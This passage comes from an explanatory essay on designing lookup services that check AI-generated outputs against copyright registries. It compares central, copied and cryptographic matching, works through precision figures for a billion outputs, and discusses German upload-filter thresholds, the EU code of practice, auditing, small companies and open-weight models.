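However, a company with a plain list of hashes could use the same guessing method to rebuild long stretches of Ruth's novel in about 5 billion guesses. A Bloom filter makes this harder, because at a false-match rate of 0.8% about 400 wrong words would pass at every step, though a language model could discard most of them as implausible. The risk matters most for unpublished books and unreleased films. Copies also go out of date, so a company might still act on an entry that the service withdrew last month.

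Cryptographic matching tries to hide both sides. One method, called private set intersection, works roughly as follows for exact matches:

1. The service converts each registered run of words into a number y, raises it to a secret power k, and publishes the results, yᵏ.
2. The AI company converts a run from its output into a number x, raises it to a random power r, and sends xʳ.
3. The service raises that number to the power k and returns xʳᵏ.
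4. The company removes r, which leaves xᵏ, and looks for it in the published list.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which it is impractical to work out the power from the result. The operator sees only scrambled numbers, and the company can't test a guess without the operator's help. But a company that checks a billion 500-word answers sends about 500 billion numbers, and it could hide many guesses about Ruth's book among them.

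The method also needs about 1,500 of these calculations for each 500-word answer. At an assumed tenth of a millisecond each, that is 0.15 seconds of processor time per answer, or about 41,000 hours for a billion answers. A large AI company could afford this. A worse limitation is that the method finds only identical codes, while perceptual hashes and embeddings depend on near matches. Cryptographers can compute similarity on encrypted data, but this takes much more computation.

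| | Central service | Copied index | Cryptographic matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Operator receives outputs, or codes it can often decode | Outputs stay with the AI company | Operator sees scrambled numbers |
| Delay | One network trip per check | Shortest | One network trip plus heavier computing |
| Cost | Falls mainly on the operator | Each company stores and updates the index | Most computing for everyone |
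| Exposure of works | Low | Highest | Low, but companies can test guesses |
| Who can count the matches | Operator and AI company | AI company only | AI company only |

As the last row shows, privacy limits public reporting, because an operator that never sees a match can't tell the public how many there were. For published books and articles, a copied index with strict reporting duties is probably the most practical choice. Indexes of unreleased works and faces are better kept in one place, since a leaked copy could not be recalled.

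### A billion outputs

In the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID claimed about 55% of protected recordings, a published figure for coverage. A detection rate of 95% is within the range that Google's engineers measured for similar technology.

Suppose AI companies check 1 billion outputs, 1 million of which contain a copied passage. The matcher detects 95% of the copies of registered works and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs.

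| Coverage | Clean outputs wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% | 95% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 522,500 | 999,000 | 34% | 52% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 950,000 | 99,900 | 90% | 95% |
| 55% | 0.01% | 522,500 | 99,900 | 84% | 52% |

Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold improves precision far more than completing the registry does. The registry's coverage mostly determines how many copies the service catches. An operator can lower the false-flag rate by requiring longer matches, but the service will then miss more short copies.

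The 34% is somewhat artificial, because it assumes that a smaller registry produces just as many false flags. If false flags fell in proportion to coverage, there would be about 549,000 and precision would stay at 49%. Precision is probably somewhere in between, since stock phrases appear in almost any large collection. The 55% is also rough, because it comes from music on YouTube and already reflects some failures of detection.

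People could not review these matches before users see the answers. At two minutes each, the 1.95 million flags in the first row would take 65,000 hours to review. If the billion outputs came from a single day, that would require about 8,100 people working eight hours each. The automatic response to a match must therefore do little harm when the match is wrong.

### Block, warn, cite, pay or log

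Mistaken blocking harms users more than other mistaken responses, so blocking suits long, nearly exact copies of confirmed works. A chatbot can also quietly rewrite the passage. This annoys users less because they may not notice, but it also means that nobody appeals a mistake.

A warning leaves the decision to the user, who knows how the output will be used, as warnings about domain names do. For example, a user can keep a quotation in a lecture but drop it from advertising copy. A citation also names the source, which suits quotations and code. If the registry lists the wrong author, though, readers may repeat the error.

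Payment requires reliable records of ownership shares and attracts fraud. If AI companies paid one cent per match, they would pay nearly $10,000 to the wrong people for every billion outputs because of the 999,000 false flags in the example. A fraudster could also register common phrases and collect payments when outputs matched them. It would be safer to hold small sums until the service has confirmed an entry.

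Logging records the match without changing the output. It is the obvious response to short matches, most of which will be coincidences or lawful quotations. It gives no remedy to an author whose work the company has copied, but it lets her find out about the copying.

A company would need thresholds to choose between these responses, and German law offers a set.

### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany's law on upload platforms, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), is meant to stop automatic filters from blocking lawful material. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work (or a whole picture), combines it with other content, and stays within a limit for short uses. The limits are 15 seconds for film or audio, 160 characters for text, and 125 kilobytes for a picture. The short-use rule covers only non-commercial uses and those that earn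 insignificant income.

Users can exceed the limits if they mark the upload as permitted by law, for example as a quotation or parody. They still have to meet the other two conditions. Here is how the rule would apply to some AI outputs, assuming no significant income:

| Output | Result under the German rule |
|---|---|
| An essay containing 140 characters of a 2,000-character poem | Presumed lawful |
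| An essay containing the whole of a 140-character poem | No presumption, because it uses more than half the work |
| A review containing 300 characters of a novel | Presumed lawful only if the user marks it as permitted |
| A new three-minute track containing 12 seconds of a long recording | Presumed lawful |
| The same 12 seconds with nothing added | No presumption, because nothing else accompanies it |

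A machine can apply most of this in milliseconds. The limits are a political compromise. An earlier German draft allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *In copyright reform Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* (2020). The final text limit of about 28 words is looser than Microsoft's 11-word limit for song lyrics but tighter than its 200-character limit for news.

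The thresholds decide what happens to an upload while a dispute is pending. They do not make short copying legal in general, as the law professor Specht-Riemenschneider stressed in a statement to the German parliament. The upload stays online, the platform tells the rightsholder, and either side can complain. An impartial person must decide the complaint within a week. A trusted rightsholder can have the upload blocked in the meantime, but only after a person has reviewed it and declared that it seriously harms the work's commercial value. The platform also owes authors payment for uses presumed lawful.

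Some of this would work poorly for AI. The law covers platforms that store and publish what users upload, and a paid chatbot might fail the income condition on every answer. File size is a poor measure of how much of a picture someone has used, because saving it at lower quality makes the file smaller. Specht-Riemenschneider also pointed out that users could no longer mark material as licensed or in the public domain. A lookup service most needs correction on these two points, because its matcher can't detect whether material is licensed or in the public domain.

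The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021), a civil-liberties organisation, objected that users have to meet several conditions at once, so platforms would still have to block many lawful uploads, such as a critic's post reproducing a very short poem in full. The limits might therefore work better as a rule that an AI company only logs matches below them than as a rule that it must block matches above them.

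There is little evidence about how the German rule works in practice. Brieske and Peukert's *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect* compared 514 documents from eight platforms, dating from before and after the rule took effect in August 2021, and found only a few changes in the platforms' published terms. The study ended in November 2021 and did not test what the platforms actually blocked, but it suggests that a detailed rule needs someone to check compliance.

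### Four ways to widen access

Arnórsson and colleagues set out four policy options for Content ID that also bear on who could register works with an AI lookup service. The simplest is to lower the cost of access through intermediaries, perhaps with a collective body acting for many small rightsholders. In their model, someone pays for such access only if

(1 − intermediary's share) × income from claims ≥ fixed cost

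Suppose a distributor charges a musician $20 a year and keeps 20% of her income from claims. She needs $25 of income to break even. Halving the fee lowers that to $12.50, while abolishing the distributor's share lowers it only to $20, so the fixed fee is the bigger obstacle for obscure musicians. If an AI service only blocks copies, musicians earn nothing from it, and even a small fee would deter them from registering. Registration would have to be free, with AI companies covering the cost as streaming services do for the MLC.

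Another option is to publish objective criteria for direct access and let rejected applicants appeal. This is inexpensive and hard to object to. A lookup service could ask for proof of identity and some evidence of authorship, rather than requiring a large catalogue of work that people often repost. But open criteria would not stop a dishonest applicant who meets them, and LatinAutorPerf entered false ownership details despite YouTube's restrictions.

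The most promising proposal for AI outputs is to give rightsholders broad access to detection while restricting the remedies. Anyone with a plausible claim could register a work and see matches, but only confirmed entries could lead to blocking or payment, so a false entry would earn nothing. However, confirmation could become the new barrier, with large publishers confirmed quickly and self-published authors waiting for months. The service could at least expose this problem by publishing waiting times by type of applicant.

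The researchers also suggest regulating the intermediaries through transparent fees, portable rights data, audits and standards for handling disputes. Vydia, which quotes a 0.02% error rate, would then have to explain how it counts errors. A musician whose distributor deleted her account by mistake could take her registration elsewhere. But intermediaries would pass on the cost of the audits, which would make it harder to lower the price of access.

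All four options cost money, and the researchers do not settle who should pay or how much is worth spending. They also suggest making rightsholders periodically reconfirm which rights they hold and in which countries. That would clear out expired claims, but it would also drop careful owners who missed an email, so a lapsed entry should stop blocking outputs before it is removed from the index.

### Records that outsiders can check

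An AI company could publish how many matches it finds per million outputs, what it does with them and how often it reverses a decision. But a rate of ten matches per million might mean that a model rarely copies or that its filter rarely detects copying, and a company that searched more thoroughly would appear worse. Reversal rates would also mislead, as they do on YouTube, so independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of matches.

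Measuring missed copies requires a separate test. An auditor could paste in passages from 1,000 books from large publishers and 1,000 self-published books, and ask the chatbot to repeat each one. Any repeated passage that was not flagged would count as a miss. This would show whether the registry protects self-published books as well as it protects those from large publishers, as the Content ID audit compared major and independent labels. It would not show how often the model copies without being asked.

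Researchers would also need a right to inspect the records. The German law gives them access to platforms' data on automatic detection and blocking, unless the platform has overriding interests. The platform can recover its costs. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest building audits into the risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms.

Ruth should be able to look up her own entry and see, for example, that three companies' models reproduced parts of her novel 14 times last month, with the length of each passage and what the company did. GEMA had to send Suno hundreds of requests to get this kind of evidence. The service would have to limit searches to confirmed owners and show them nothing about the models' users.

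Storing a record of each flag costs little. If a record with the time, model version, entry, matching words and response takes 500 bytes, the 1.95 million flags in the first example take up about one gigabyte. Storing all billion outputs at 3,000 bytes each would take three terabytes, which is also affordable but worse for privacy. The full log would contain everything people asked for, while the log of flags would contain mostly text already in the registry.

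The smaller log could also leave out names and give each user a case number for appeals, as StopNCII does. But without names, a company could not see that somebody was collecting a whole novel in pieces of 160 characters, which would take about 3,600 requests. To detect this, it would have to count matches per user and per book, which would create a record of what each person has been trying to read. Deleting the counts after a few weeks would reduce the privacy risk, but the company would then miss someone who copied a book more slowly.

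### What the EU code asks about outputs

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its copyright chapter (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Both commitments apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another business.

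Signatories must also name a contact for rightsholders, accept electronic complaints and act on them within a reasonable time. They may ignore a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that the same rightsholder has already made.

An earlier draft of the code would have required companies to try to prevent overfitting, which can cause a model to memorise its training material. The final code replaced this with safeguards on outputs (COMMUNIA, 2025). A company can therefore meet this commitment by filtering outputs even if its model still retains a protected work, which would not have satisfied the Munich court.

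Signatories to the code don't have to use a shared registry, measure how well their filters work, keep logs or publish match rates. The code's safeguards refer to training content, so they seem to leave out articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web or a user pastes in. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain that companies' descriptions of how they filter training data are taken on trust and checked only after somebody reports an infringement. Descriptions of output filters would have the same weakness.

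The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names 21, with a note that some may not appear immediately. Those named include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show that it meets its copyright duties in some other way. Neither Suno nor Udio is on the list.

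At a meeting in March 2026, the signatories discussed ways to reduce copyright risks in outputs, from data selection to deployment, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that by July the copyright discussion had moved to web crawling and opt-outs. This group would be well placed to agree on a common test for filters, a smaller step than a common registry.

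### Lawful speech and small companies

Tech Policy Press' *From Upload to Output Filters* criticized the code's second draft, arguing that strict duties on outputs would repeat the logic of upload filters in a more problematic form. The worry is reasonable because an upload filter acts when somebody publishes, while an output filter acts on a private exchange, where someone may be studying a poem or drafting a parody. Sora's refusal to draw Winnie the Pooh showed how easily a cautious company blocks too much.

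Withholding a passage from a chatbot user interferes with her less than removing her video from a platform, because she can still copy the passage from the book. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) called a later draft of the code unnecessarily restrictive on copyright but agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected works. A service that blocked only long copies, and warned about or logged shorter ones, would answer much of the objection. It would not help someone who depends on the chatbot to read aloud or translate a text she has lawfully bought, so companies would need an exception for material that users supply.

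Cost is a harder problem because a flat fee weighs most on small companies. If connecting to the service costs $500,000 a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay 0.01% of its revenue, and a start-up with $5 million would pay 10%. Large companies might even welcome a requirement to connect, since it would burden smaller competitors more. Fees based on the number of outputs would narrow the gap. Under the EU code, proportionate measures should take account of a provider's size. German law similarly exempts small, young upload platforms from filtering while they attract no more than 5 million visitors a month.

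Exempting small companies would leave gaps, because a small company can run a model that has memorised as much as a large one's. Giving small companies a free copy of the index would be better, if rightsholders accepted the greater risk of exposing their works. The companies that paid for the service would also want a say in running it. Publishers hold most of the votes on the MLC's board, and a lookup service would invite the same suspicion if AI companies held most of its board seats.

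### Open-weight models and borrowed styles

None of the three designs covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's internal numbers) so that people can run the models on their own computers, with or without a filter. The EU code makes allowance for this. Signatories that release models under free and open-source licences commit to stating in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, without changing the licence. Meta has not signed the code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also publish their models' weights, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

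Before releasing a model, a developer could still generate millions of outputs, check them against the lookup service's index and retrain the model if it reproduces registered works. Companies that host open models for others could query the service as OpenAI would. Content ID would check anything that users later post to YouTube. Together these checks might catch most large-scale copying, but they would miss a person who generates a novel at home and keeps it there, just as they would miss someone who scans one.

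Many illustrators and musicians object more to a flood of work in their style than to exact copies. No registry can store a style, because a style has no fixed form to compare against. An embedding would place an illustrator's work close to that of their teachers, admirers and imitators without showing who borrowed from whom. A service that tried to protect style would also flag human artists who learned from the same sources.

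A levy might help these artists where matching can't. The proposal for a copyright office with access to AI outputs also mentions one, suggested by the legal scholar Senftleben, under which AI companies would pay the cultural sector according to what their models produce. Because a levy needs no matches, it would also cover influence that leaves no recognisable copy. But it would allocate the money only roughly, and somebody would still have to decide which illustrators receive it.
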